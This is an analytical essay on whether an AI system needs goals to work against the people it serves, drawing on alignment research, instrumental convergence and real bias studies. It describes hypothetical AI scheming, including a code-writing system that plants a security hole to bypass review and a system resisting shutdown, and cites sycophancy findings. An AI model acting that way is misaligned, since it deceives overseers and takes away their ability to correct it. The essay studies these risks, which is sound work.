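# Whether a system must be goal-directed to work against its principal's interests

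## What does it mean to work against a principal, and what counts as having a goal?

The *principal* of an artificial intelligence (AI) system is the person or organisation it should serve. Economists and lawyers use the same word for someone another party acts for. AI safety research is largely about systems that might work against their principals, and the best-known arguments begin with a system that has its own goals. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), for example, argue in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* that very capable future systems could learn and pursue goals that humans would consider undesirable. It is less clear whether a system needs goals to work against its principal. A program that only predicts, scores or ranks can also harm the people who rely on it. If it can do so persistently, or in ways that survive correction, then building AI without goals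 is not enough to make it safe.

Suppose a hospital buys a program that scores each emergency patient's urgency from their record, and a nurse uses the ranked list to decide whom to see next. After some months, the doctors notice that several patients ranked near the bottom were very ill. These errors alone don't show that the program works against the hospital. A faulty thermometer also misleads a hospital, but nobody would say it works against anyone, whereas a clerk who quietly moved his friends up the list would be working against the hospital. The program might resemble either one. To tell which, we would need to know whether the errors form a pattern, what happens when the hospital tries to correct them, and perhaps what goes on inside the program.

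### Principals and grades of divergence

The program has more than one principal. The nurse who reads the list is its *user*, the hospital is the *deploying company*, and the software firm that built it is the *developer*. The nurse wants a list she can defend at the end of her shift, the hospital may want shorter waits as well as fewer deaths, and the firm wants a product it can sell to other hospitals. An output can serve one of them and hurt another, so a claim that the program works against its principal must specify which principal. The patients have the most at stake, but they are not principals in the ordinary sense, because the program serves them only through the hospital, which owes them care.

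Writers on AI safety mostly measure a system's divergence against its developer's intent. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind plans to handle the risks of artificial general intelligence. It calls it misuse when a user has the system cause harm against the developer's intent, and misalignment when the system itself knowingly causes such harm. If a firm tunes its triage program to send fewer people to intensive care because another customer, an insurer, asked for it, neither term covers the harm to the hospital, because the program does what its developer intends.

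Divergence also comes in degrees. *Incidental harm* is damage from an error that has no consistent direction. Suppose a patient's daughter tells the ambulance crew that he fainted twice, the crew tells the nurse at the door, and nobody types it in. The program reads only the record and ranks him fortieth. The next omission will concern a different patient and may push that patient's ranking too high instead of too low. Shah and colleagues describe this problem in general terms, noting that medical staff often pass on key information by word of mouth and that an AI system with only the digital records may decide badly without it.

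In *systematic divergence*, behaviour repeatedly departs from the principal's interests in the same direction. Suppose staff in earlier years gave low urgency scores to patients who needed an interpreter, because taking their history was slow, and the firm trained the program on those scores. The program now consistently ranks such patients too low. Shah and colleagues list real cases, including decision-support systems that disproportionately rejected loan applications from minority groups. They also cite an experiment on sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with whoever is asking. Users asked a model to comment on an argument and mentioned whether they liked it, and the model's evaluation matched the user's view 80% of the time. A user who wanted an honest opinion did not get one, because the error was always towards the user's own view.

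*Adaptive opposition* is divergence in which the system finds a new route when the principal blocks the old one. Shah and colleagues illustrate it with an invented scenario in which a developer trains a system to write software and rewards it for each proposed change that goes into use. The system learns the goal of getting its changes into use, which differs slightly from writing good code, and it takes shortcuts where the human reviewers are unlikely to notice. The developer comes to trust it, widens its permissions and checks it less. The system then slips in a change with a security hole that later lets it bypass review and put into use code the reviewers would have rejected.

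The triage program shows a difficulty with this last grade. Suppose the hospital discovers the bias and deletes the field that records the need for an interpreter. If the firm then retrains the program on the same old scores, the new version may reproduce much of the bias using surnames and postcodes. To the hospital, it may look as if the program has found a way around the fix, but the training process found it by searching again for whatever predicts the old scores. A claim of adaptive opposition should therefore specify whether the adapting happens in the deployed system or in the process that keeps producing new versions of it.

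Whether opposition requires a goal is a separate question for each grade. Nobody doubts that a program without goals can cause incidental harm. Adaptive opposition does seem to require a goal, since a system that keeps finding new routes to the same result looks very much like it has one. Most of the disagreement is about systematic divergence, and how far it can go before it becomes adaptive opposition.

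### Accounts of goal-directedness

The philosopher Daniel Dennett tied goals to prediction. To take what he called the *intentional stance* towards a thing is to treat it as a rational agent. One works out which beliefs it ought to have, given its place in the world, and which desires it ought to have, given its purpose, and then predicts that it will act on those beliefs to further those desires. Someone playing against a chess computer could in principle work out its moves from the code, but it is far easier to assume that the machine wants to win and knows where the pieces are. Lancaster University's *The Intentional Stance* explains that an object is an "intentional system" if treating it in this way predicts its behaviour successfully and most efficiently. It does not matter for this test whether the object "really" has purposes.

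Having a goal is then partly a fact about the observer. The player needs to suppose that the chess computer wants to win, while an engineer with the code and enough computing power might not. Even very simple devices can pass this test. Dennett allowed that one can take the intentional stance towards a thermostat, saying that it perceives that the room is below 65 degrees, wants it to be at 65, and thinks that closing the switch will help. Bennett's *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* adds the condition that the goal must unify behaviours that have no single mechanical explanation. An animal seeks food in many ways, in response to many sensory inputs, and a physiological account is unlikely to find anything common to these behaviours that is absent from the rest of what the animal does. The idea that it is looking for food unites them. A thermostat doesn't meet this condition, because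 one mechanical explanation covers every time its switch closes.

By Bennett's condition, saying that the triage program "wants" patients with interpreters to wait is justified only if it predicts something that the mechanical description does not. For instance, it might predict that if the interpreter field were removed, the program would start to exploit some other feature of the record, even with its weights unchanged. An ordinary scoring formula would not do this, because it keeps applying the same weights to whatever fields remain.

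Starting from Dennett, Ward (2025) argues in *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* that a system has agency to the extent that it adapts its behaviour robustly, in a range of general environments, to achieve coherent goals. A program that learned chess by trial and error adapts in order to win, but only at chess. Language models can handle almost any subject, but they may also change their answers for arbitrary reasons, such as an irrelevant feature of the question's wording. Ward found the evidence about the language models of that time mixed. How far newer models meet the condition has to be measured, because the definition alone can't settle it.

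Other researchers use definitions that depend on what happens inside the system. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) call a system an *optimiser* if it internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. By this definition, two systems can behave identically even though only one of them is an optimiser.

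The standard illustration is a bottle cap, which the researcher Daniel Filan used against a definition of optimisation based only on results. Under that definition, restated in *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, a system optimises for a goal if the goal is better achieved than it would be if the system did not exist or had been scrambled at random. A bottle cap meets this definition because water would leave the bottle if the cap were missing or had a hole in it. But the cap is only a rigid object of a certain shape. Its designer did the optimising by going through possible shapes until one held water. Filan also gave the example of his liver. He would earn nothing without a working liver, but it would be strange to say that the liver optimises his bank balance.

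The definition also fails in the opposite direction. *Frankfurt-style counterexamples* shows this by adapting the Frankfurt case, a thought experiment from moral philosophy against the principle that people are responsible only for what they could have avoided doing. The machine version involves an optimiser whose absence would change nothing. For example, a route planner might compare thousands of routes while a second planner stands by to produce the same route if the first breaks down. Removing the first planner would make nobody's journey longer, even though it was clearly searching.

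An *optimised system* is one that a search has shaped, whether or not it does any searching itself. An *optimiser* is a system that searches. Hubinger and colleagues note that neural networks which classify images are products of optimisation but do not, in general, perform any. The same is true of the triage program. A training algorithm searched through possible weights and kept the ones that best matched the old scores, and the program's bias comes from that search. When a patient arrives, the program only multiplies and adds.

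A learned system can nevertheless become an optimiser without anyone having planned it, which worries Hubinger and colleagues. They imagine a developer who trains a program to walk through mazes and rewards it for reaching a door. Every door in training is red. In a new maze with blue doors and red objects, the program might head for the doors, or it might navigate competently to the red objects. If it goes to the red objects, it has kept its skill at navigating mazes but is not pursuing the intended objective. They call the goal that one would infer from a system's behaviour its *behavioural objective*, and point out that even a bottle cap has one, which is to behave like a bottle cap. An objective of this kind fits every object, so it predicts nothing. A behavioural objective becomes informative when the behaviour makes sense as a coherent attempt to change the world in some direction.

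The search account has weaknesses, some of which its proponents admit. They assume that search is enough to give a system coherent objectives, but say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for this. It is also hard to say what, if anything, a human brain represents explicitly, even though people are the clearest example of goal-directed beings. The definition also counts gradient descent, which adjusts a network's weights in small steps, as an optimiser, even though gradient descent makes no plans about the world.

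*The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) comes from LawZero, where the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and others are trying to build capable AI without goals. It rests agency on three pillars, each a matter of degree. *Affordances* are the actions open to a system. A bathroom scale can only display a weight, while a language model with internet access can send emails and run code. *Goal-directedness* is the capacity to prefer some outcomes to others and to favour behaviour that leads to them. *Intelligence* covers learning, memory and reasoning. A system is agentic to the extent that it has all three, and Fornasiere and colleagues hold that taking away any one removes much of the risk. A clever system with goals but no affordances cannot affect the world. The proposal to keep AI as a *tool*, which returns an answer and leaves the action to a person, relies on this.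 They also argue that a clever system with many affordances but no goals has no reason to use them in any particular direction. That step needs care, because the interpreter bias gives the triage program's errors a definite direction without supplying a reason.

Their mark of goal-directedness is a broken symmetry, a preference for one outcome over another with all else equal. A chess engine prefers winning to losing. An ordinary classifier, in their view, has no such preference, but a classifier whose makers put double weight on one class does. A little arithmetic shows the difference. Let q be the true share of critically ill patients among those with a given record, and p the probability that the triage program reports. Standard training charges the program −log p for each patient who is critically ill and −log(1 − p) for each one who is not, so the average penalty is

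−q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p).

This is lowest at p = q, and the program does best by reporting the true risk. If the firm counts every critically ill patient w times, the first term grows by the factor w and the minimum moves to

p = wq / (wq + 1 − q).

With w = 2, the program outputs 33% for a patient whose true risk is 20%. The patients stay in the same order, because p still rises with q, but more of them cross any fixed alarm threshold. The hospital may well want this if it considers a missed heart attack worse than a false alarm.

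This is a goal only in a weak sense. The program with double weights does not search through options when a patient arrives, so it is not an optimiser in Hubinger and colleagues' sense. Its numbers would also stay the same if high scores stopped getting patients seen sooner. Language models are harder to classify. A model that only reproduces the statistics of human text is not goal-directed relative to that text, as Fornasiere and colleagues put it, but further training can give it goals. A *scaffold*, the ordinary code around a model that decides when to call it and what to do with its output, can also give it goals.

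For the question of opposition, the most useful definition is based on outcomes. A system is *goal-directed* to the extent that it selects outputs because of the outcomes they bring about, and changes them when other outputs would bring those outcomes about better. The system doesn't need an explicit objective, but a lopsided weighting is not enough. This definition keeps the best part of Dennett's approach, which is that we can test it by changing which outputs lead to the outcome and seeing whether the behaviour follows. An *agent* is a system with a high degree of both goal-directedness and ability to act on the world.

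### Definitions of misalignment

*Misalignment* is the usual technical word for a system at odds with the people it should serve, and some definitions of it imply that only a system with goals can be misaligned. The philosopher Thorstad (2026) lists several definitions in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, including one from Richard Ngo and Adam Bales, who call goals misaligned if they are "undesirable from a human perspective". This makes misalignment a property of goals, so a system without goals cannot be misaligned. That conclusion follows from the definition alone and is not a finding about AI, and the biased triage program is still harmful even if it needs another name. The definition is also very easy to satisfy once a system does have goals. Thorstad observes that a system that placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would count as misaligned.

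The philosopher Joe Carlsmith instead defines misaligned *behaviour* as behaviour that the designers did not intend and that results from problems with the system's objectives. If a trading program was trying to make money but lost it by misjudging a share price, Carlsmith would not call it misaligned, because its objectives were sound. This definition focuses on conduct rather than goals, but it still requires faulty objectives as the cause. The triage program has no objectives if the word means something that the system itself pursues, but the old biased scores count as a faulty objective if the word can also mean the target that the developers set in training. Carlsmith admits to having no rigorous way to tell whether unintended behaviour comes from objectives or from other defects. AI Impacts' *New report* quotes a similar 2019 definition by Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, in which an AI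 is misaligned when it chooses its behaviour by a reward function that differs from the true welfare of the people concerned.

Leonard Dung's definition, also in Thorstad's collection, shows how awkwardly this vocabulary fits a system without goals. Dung calls a model aligned if it pursues goals, has values or optimises an objective function that correspond to what its designers want, and misaligned otherwise. Taken literally, this definition makes a pocket calculator misaligned, since it does none of these things.

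Google DeepMind's definition does not require a goal. Behaviour is misaligned, according to Shah and colleagues, if it produces harmful outputs for *intrinsic reasons* that the designers would not endorse. An intrinsic reason is a factor that the system could in principle predict, so it must be present in the system or in its training. The system need not be able to state the factor, as long as researchers could train a probe, a small additional model, to detect it in the system's internal activity. Shah and colleagues say that a misaligned system "knowingly" causes harm in this broad sense. If a system makes a joke about death that would usually be funny, and nobody has told it that the user is at a funeral, it has made a mistake but is not misaligned, because the reason for the harm lies outside the system. A loan program that marks applicants down for belonging to a protected group is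 misaligned, because some part of the model changes the evaluation on that ground. The triage program's treatment of patients with interpreters fits the definition just as well.

Shah and colleagues do not apply this broad definition consistently. They classify the loan program as a model with "short-horizon goals", yet their overview of risks names an adversarial AI as the key driver of misalignment, a description that fits a loan-scoring formula poorly and the code-writing system in their scenario much better. They also say that long-horizon goals are what make misalignment hard to address and potentially severe. Their definition therefore covers both systematic divergence and adaptive opposition, though a skewed training set and a system that evades its reviewers need very different remedies.

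The distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic reasons also does not match the distinction between systematic and incidental harm. Suppose ambulance crews always report fainting by word of mouth, and the records do not show who came by ambulance. The triage program will underrate those patients year after year. By DeepMind's definition, each case is a mistake, because the missing fact is nowhere in the program or its training. But for the hospital the divergence is systematic, and more training on the same records will not remove it.

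## Why might opposing a principal require a goal?

The triage program would keep underrating the same patients until someone switched it off, but it would do nothing to stop the hospital from replacing it. Many researchers think that serious resistance requires a goal, for two reasons. If a system has a goal, being corrected could keep it from achieving that goal, so it has a reason to resist. The worst harms also require many things to go wrong together, which seldom happens by accident.

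### Instrumental convergence

Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that an AI system with a harmless goal can still do harm. He described several "drives", meaning tendencies that any sufficiently advanced system will have unless its designers explicitly counteract them. He argued that goal-seeking systems will tend to improve themselves, and he expected almost all of them to protect their goals from modification, protect themselves from damage and acquire resources.

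The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed this idea in 2012 into the thesis of *instrumental convergence*. An agent values a *final* goal for its own sake and an *instrumental* goal because it helps achieve something else. Bostrom held that some instrumental goals, such as staying in operation and gaining resources, raise the chances of achieving many different final goals in many situations. He inferred that many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, uses the stock example of an agent that wants as many paperclips as possible to exist. Changing its goal to having as few as possible would probably result in fewer paperclips, so its present goal gives it a reason to prevent the change.

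Suppose the hospital replaced the triage program with a far more capable system, gave it the goal of keeping waits short, and let it run the emergency department. When the staff notice that it sends seriously ill patients home, they prepare to shut it down. Waits will get longer once it is gone, so the system has a reason to prevent the shutdown, although nobody gave it a goal about its own survival.

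A little mathematics shows why the content of the goal matters so little. Let A be the set of results an agent could bring about after a correction, and B the set it could bring about without one. If B contains everything in A and more besides, then for any measure u of how good a result is,

max of u over B ≥ max of u over A.

The best option in a set is at least as good as the best option in any subset, by whatever standard the agent uses. Shutdown usually reduces an agent's options drastically. *The Veto Variable* (2026) applies similar reasoning to human override in general, treating it as a disadvantage to an agent whatever the agent's goal.

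Instrumental convergence explains why a goal would give a system a reason to resist correction, but it does not show that resistance requires a goal. That would be true only if nothing else produced resistance.

### Passive hazards and active resistance

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, comes closest to supplying the missing step. His argument concerns systems that meet three conditions:

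- *Advanced capability*: the system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, hacking, military strategy or persuasion.
- *Agentic planning*: it makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world.
- *Strategic awareness*: that model represents, with reasonable accuracy, what would follow from gaining and keeping power over people and the environment.

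Without each of these conditions, the argument that a system would resist has a gap. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, plans its moves, but its model covers only the board, so it cannot take account of someone switching it off. A language model that writes an excellent business plan on request does not meet the planning condition unless it chose the plan to promote an objective of its own. Carlsmith does not require a planner to be able to act directly on the world, so a program that only answers questions can meet the condition if it plans its answers to bring something about.

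Carlsmith calls the damage from a plane crash or a nuclear meltdown passive. Nuclear contamination is hard to clean up and contain, but it isn't trying to spread, whereas a capable agent with a bad objective would be trying to undermine the people working to stop it. Carlsmith also describes a system with a flawed objective that runs an electrical grid. During certain storms, it sends power only to town A, though its designers wanted it to supply town B as well. This could seriously harm town B, but engineers can take back control of the grid. The problem would be far more serious if the system hacked into other computers to calculate better ways of supplying town A, or resisted the engineers' attempts to remove it.

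Carlsmith accepts that systems which do not seek power may cause a lot of harm, but he argues that the power they already have limits this harm, and that they won't try to keep that power when people intervene. He therefore finds it hard to see how people would fail to notice and correct the problem before it threatened humanity's whole future. By this argument, a goal is close to necessary only for the very largest harms, and only if people notice the problem in time. If a hospital never discovers that its triage program is biased, the program will go on harming patients for years without having to resist anyone.

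*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) challenges the claim even for the largest harms. If a network of institutions and infrastructure is vulnerable enough, a single action by an AI system could start a chain of failures that continues after the system stops acting. Agency and coordination would then contribute to the risk in some cases without being necessary in all of them. But this possibility remains abstract until someone specifies, for a particular case, the first action, how the damage spreads and which barriers would have to fail.

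Living things pose a different difficulty. Carlsmith grants in a footnote that pathogens and computer viruses are a closer analogy to power-seeking AI than nuclear waste is, though they lack the relevant agency and intelligence. Bacteria can become resistant to one antibiotic after another without planning to. Random mutation produces variants, the drug kills most of them, and the survivors multiply. To the doctor, the infection seems to find a way around each treatment. Selection produces the resistance that planning produces in Carlsmith's agents. The missing step therefore holds only for a system that no longer changes. If developers repeatedly keep whichever versions of a system pass their checks, they could produce resistance without a goal, much as retraining could bring back the triage program's bias.

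### The coordination argument

The other argument that opposing a principal requires a goal is based on probability. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) make it in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, as part of LawZero's attempt to build a capable system without goals. They admit that it is hard to be sure what a system intends, but argue that intention has a recognisable statistical signature: the system reliably produces an outcome that unaimed behaviour would almost never reach. Some harms are outcomes of this kind, because they require many outputs to go wrong in ways that fit together.

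Suppose a harmful plan must get past twenty safety checks, and each check wrongly passes it with probability 1 in 100. If the errors are independent, the probability that all twenty checks fail is

(1/100)²⁰ = 10⁻⁴⁰.

A billion attempts every second since the beginning of the universe would total fewer than 10²⁷, so we would not expect even one to succeed. If such a plan did get through, bad luck could not plausibly explain it, and we would naturally suspect that something was aiming at the result.

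Now suppose that one shared cause makes all twenty checks fail, and that it occurs 1 time in 100. Perhaps all the checks rely on the same faulty database. Even if the checks also make independent errors at the old rate whenever the shared cause is absent, the probability that all twenty fail is

0.01 + 0.99 × 10⁻⁴⁰ ≈ 0.01.

The plan now succeeds about 1 time in 100. Testing the checks one at a time might not reveal the difference, because if the shared cause is the only source of error, each check still fails 1 time in 100, as in the independent case. An engineer who measured the twenty error rates separately and multiplied them would underestimate the plan's chance of success by a factor of 10³⁸. Even a shared cause that occurred once in a million attempts would let the plan succeed far more often than independent errors would.

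In a larger example from Bengio and colleagues, a predictor serves as a *guardrail* for a mental-health chatbot, estimating the risk of each reply and blocking those that seem dangerous. Severe harm to 100 initially healthy users might require the guardrail to misjudge 100 replies to each of them, or 10,000 replies in all. Suppose 1 in 100 of the predictors that training might produce with a similar overall error would make any given one of these mistakes. If the mistakes are independent, the fraction of predictors that would make all of them is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

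Bengio and colleagues offer this number only to give a sense of scale, and the theorem that bounds the risk does not assume independence. Errors may be correlated because a single network makes all 10,000 judgements. If training left it with a tendency to treat any affectionate reply as safe, that tendency could account for thousands of the mistakes. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge in their appendix that dangerous predictors stop being rare if a predictor can vary widely in the ways that produce harmful errors without much effect on its training score.

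*Coordination* in this argument means that the errors have a common cause. That cause could be a goal, because a system that aims at an outcome will choose each output to fit it, but it could also be a shared bias. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* similarly argues that separate systems may produce correlated errors if they share models, data or instructions. Technical and institutional links can then spread those errors without any AI directing the process.

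Suppose investigators discover that all twenty checks approved a harmful plan. The probability of this happening through independent errors is 10⁻⁴⁰, so they can rule out that explanation. But a goal and a shared bias might each make the result almost certain. If the investigators thought beforehand that a bias was ten times as likely as a goal, they should still think so afterwards.

The coordination argument is stronger when the harm requires a complicated pattern of errors. Bengio and colleagues point out that a dangerous predictor must also give the ordinary, accurate answers that keep it in use. A guardrail that called everything safe would fail every check together, but its operators would soon notice. If the harm requires a guardrail to be wrong on a particular twenty cases out of forty and right on the others, it requires one of about a trillion possible patterns of answers, and simple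 biases produce only a few of these. A system with a goal could produce the required pattern by selecting its errors for their effect. A harm that needs only the same mistake repeated is therefore very little evidence of a goal, and the evidence gets stronger the more precisely the errors have to be placed.

### Adjusting to countermeasures

A fixed bias also differs from a goal in what happens after someone tries to correct it. Suppose the triage program scores patients with interpreters ten points too low. The hospital can fix this by adding ten points to their scores. If the program instead aimed to keep these patients waiting, and could observe how long they waited, it would lower their scores by another ten points.

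Bengio and colleagues analyse a simple model that makes precise the difference between steering towards a target and pushing constantly in one direction. Steering needs feedback that depends on the current position, which a constant push lacks. In the model, a number moves up or down by one at each step. A system's published predictions influence which way it moves, but can never make either direction more than 75% likely. If a system always makes an upward step 75% likely, the number rises by half a unit per step on average, passes 10 after about twenty steps, and keeps going. If a system instead steers towards 10, making an upward step 75% likely below 10 and 25% likely above it, the number climbs to 10 and stays near it.

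An experimenter could tell the two systems apart by moving the number up, but not by moving it down. If she moves it down to −20, it climbs back under both systems. If she moves it up to 40, the steering system brings it back to about 10 in roughly sixty steps, while the constant push carries it further away. So a harmful result that returns after one correction is weak evidence of a goal. A better test is to try several different corrections and see whether the system's behaviour changes to suit each one.

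Feedback alone is not quite enough for adaptive opposition, because the system would have to find another method when its first one fails. A thermostat responds to an open window by running the heating for longer, but if someone disconnects the boiler, it keeps closing the same switch and cannot look for another way to heat the room.

An OpenAI experiment that Carlsmith describes comes closer. OpenAI trained two teams of programs to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world with movable blocks and ramps. It rewarded the hiders for staying out of sight and the seekers for seeing them, and gave neither team any direct reward for touching the objects. The hiders nevertheless learned to use the blocks to barricade themselves in a room. The seekers learned to get in with a ramp, and the hiders then learned to take the ramp first and lock it inside the room.

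This illustrates instrumental convergence well, since both teams came to control resources that nobody had told them to control. It is weaker evidence about what a goal does in a finished system, because the teams learned these countermoves during training. The training process, rather than the trained programs, may have found them. Carlsmith himself says it is unclear how much planning to ascribe to the programs.

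The argument that opposing a principal requires a goal is therefore strongest when a system with fixed weights keeps finding new routes to the same harmful result as its principal closes the old ones. A bias might survive one or two countermeasures by chance, but it can't respond to ones that nobody had thought of when the system was trained.

### Whether a goal is enough

If a goal is necessary for opposition, a system without goals cannot oppose its principal. A system with a goal might still not oppose its principal, unless having a goal is also sufficient. Instrumental convergence mostly concerns sufficiency, and Thorstad thinks its defenders have shown much less than they need.

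He separates three claims that are easy to run together:

- Power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals.
- A wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue power.
- They would be likely to pursue it so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

Bostrom's thesis moves from the first claim to the second, but the argument for catastrophe requires the third. Thorstad says that money would help with many of his goals, yet he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and the welfare of others. An AI agent might similarly have several goals, and some might rule out the most effective means of achieving the others. To establish the third claim, one would have to show that the agent cares so little about the consequences that it would accept disempowering humanity to gain power.

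Defenders of the argument often reply that training can produce unintended goals, as in the imagined maze with red doors. Thorstad accepts this and mentions a real program that learned to collect keys and ignore the chests they opened, but he thinks such cases depend on very simple systems. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to imagine itself as a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would consider giving every living person tumours to speed up its research. The model refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This shows that it understood what was wrong with the plan, but it is much weaker evidence about how a system would act, because describing the right choice is a different task from making it under pressure to complete a job.

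Thorstad's criticism of the mathematical arguments is stronger. The best known of these arguments come from Alexander Turner and colleagues, who proved in 2021 that keeping options open tends to be optimal for an agent in a certain class of decision problems. "Tends" here means for most ways of assigning rewards to states. As a simplified example, suppose an agent chooses which of four states to end up in, one of which is shutdown, and four different rewards are shuffled among the states at random. Shutdown gets the highest reward in only a quarter of the shuffles, so three quarters of the possible agents would avoid it.

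Thorstad asks what would happen if designers replaced the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that an agent can never leave. In the simplified case, suppose Dreamland contains 97 states in which the agent only counts sheep, and the three other states remain. The highest reward now falls in Dreamland in 97% of the shuffles. If the counting method predicts behaviour, designers can solve the problem by offering agents Dreamland. But the number of states doesn't reliably predict what an intelligent agent would do if it would see that all the states in Dreamland are much the same.

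We also cannot learn much about an agent from a result about most shuffles of its values. Thorstad would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Swapping those two values would make him a robber, but it does not follow that he could easily have become one. Adding blackmail and murder to his options increases the number of shuffles that favour crime, but does not make him more likely to commit a crime. AI agents also acquire their values through training, which is imperfect but far from a random draw.

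Tarsney gives the best reply, though he was responding to an earlier version of Thorstad's paper. He agrees that the existing theorems depend on restrictive assumptions. He starts from a more general account of power, in which an agent has more power when it can choose from a larger set of *lotteries* (probability distributions over final outcomes). He then supposes that we know nothing about the agent's goals except that it maximises expected utility and is not indifferent between all outcomes. Under several natural definitions of "larger", such an agent is at least as likely to choose more power as less, and under some it is more likely to choose more.

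Tarsney also proves that this result has limits, because many situations cannot be ranked by power. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. On one path, the agent can eliminate any one of them and leave the other nine equally likely. On another, it can raise the chance of any one outcome to 3 in 12 and leave the others at 1 in 12 each. An agent that is content with every outcome but one prefers the first path because it can eliminate the bad outcome, which would still have a 1 in 12 chance on the second. An agent that wants only one of the ten prefers the second path, which gives it a 25% chance of that outcome instead of about 11%. Nobody can say which path offers more power without knowing something about the agent's goals.

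The limits matter less when an agent could gain nearly absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. An agent with almost any goal would prefer that position to the alternatives. Suppose success is worth 1, failure 0, and leaving things as they are v. An agent that maximises expected utility will try to gain such power if its chance of success is greater than v. If v is 0.9, it needs a chance above 90%, but if v is 0.2, it needs only a chance above 20%. Tarsney therefore thinks that instrumental convergence predicts little about agents in a world like the present one, where even the most powerful people cannot hope for absolute power and seeking it carries great risks. It predicts more about agents with superhuman capabilities and a good chance of success.

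This reply also weakens the comparison with bank robbery. Carlsmith observes that most people would cross the street to pick up a cheque for a billion dollars, though most don't devote their lives to founding a billion-dollar company. People usually hold back partly because of ethics, but also because their abilities are limited and the laws and people around them constrain them. A much more capable agent might face fewer of these limits.

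Tarsney does not answer Thorstad's point that training is not a random draw. He says he has not argued that the goals of real AI agents will be anything like random, and that their values might make them averse to power. He also leaves open how much more likely an agent is to choose more power than less when trying to gain it has downsides. *The Veto Variable* similarly concedes about its own result that "direction without magnitude yields an incentive, not a prediction". Predicting what a particular agent will do would require knowing which goals its training produced and how strongly it holds any that count against seeking power.

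## Can a system without goals diverge from its principal systematically?

Hospital records don't directly measure urgency, so the firm that built the triage program trained it on old staff scores. These scores are a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that training uses in place of what the principal wants. Training searches for the weights that best reproduce the proxy, and the finished program applies those weights to every new patient without doing any search itself.

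A short calculation shows why the resulting errors lean one way. Let h be a patient's true urgency, y the score that staff gave, and e the gap between them, so that y = h + e. If training penalises the squared error, the best prediction for patients with record x is their average score:

p(x) = E[y | x] = E[h | x] + E[e | x].

If some nurses score too high and others too low at random, their errors average out and the last term is zero. If staff take ten points off every patient who needs an interpreter, the last term is −10 for every record that shows this need, and more data only brings the program closer to −10. Training averages out the random faults in a proxy, but a well-trained program can reproduce the consistent ones very accurately.

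The coordination argument gives no protection here, because this kind of harm needs only one mistake, repeated.

### A health-risk score trained on cost

A commercial program in American healthcare had a fault of this kind. Health systems and insurers used it to choose patients for care management schemes, which give people with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra appointments. By industry estimates, programs of this type scored about 200 million people in the United States each year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined the program at a large academic hospital. Unlike most outside researchers, they could see its inputs, its outputs and the training target its manufacturer had chosen.

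The study compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 White patients. A score above the 97th percentile put a patient forward for the scheme automatically. At that score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same score. A simulation replaced healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the margin. This raised Black patients' share of those put forward from 17.7% to 46.5%.

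The manufacturer had trained the program, whose inputs did not include race, to predict each patient's cost in the following year. It did this about equally well for Black and White patients. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost $1,801 a year less. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest reasons including difficulty getting to appointments, lower trust in the health system and differences in how doctors treat Black patients. If y is cost, the gap e is lower for Black patients at a given level of illness, so even a perfect forecast of cost would be biased as a measure of health.

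The principal here is the health system that uses the score. Its scheme was meant to find people with complex health needs, and the score was consistently wrong for that purpose. Total cost was a doubtful target even for a principal that cared mostly about money, although it seemed reasonable because the scheme also had to save money. Such schemes save money mainly by preventing emergencies. Obermeyer and colleagues trained new predictors on different targets and compared the patients each one placed at highest risk. Black patients made up 14.1% of this group when the target was total cost, 21.0% when it was the cost of emergency visits and hospital stays alone, and 26.7% when it was the number of chronic conditions that flared up.

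Doctors corrected little of the bias. The program referred patients scoring above the 55th percentile to their own doctors, who could consider them for the scheme. Of those who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have produced 18.3%, while choosing those with the worst predicted health would have produced 26.9%.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias, which had arisen even though race was not an input. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The manufacturer and the researchers then experimented with a new training target, an index that combined health with cost, and kept the same inputs and training process. The excess fell 84%, to 7,758, and nothing in the program counteracted the change.

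### Feeds ranked by engagement

Unlike a risk score, a social media feed's program also selects what people see. In April 2023, Twitter's ranking program predicted ten kinds of engagement with each tweet, such as whether the user would reply to it or linger on it for at least two minutes. These predictions are a proxy for what the user wants to see.

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) tested how good a proxy engagement is in an experiment with 806 American Twitter users. For each person, they collected the top ten tweets from the engagement-ranked feed and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants rated all the tweets in shuffled order. The engagement-ranked tweets expressed more anger than the recent ones, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards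 the reader's political opponents, by 0.24. They also made readers feel worse about those opponents, by 0.17.

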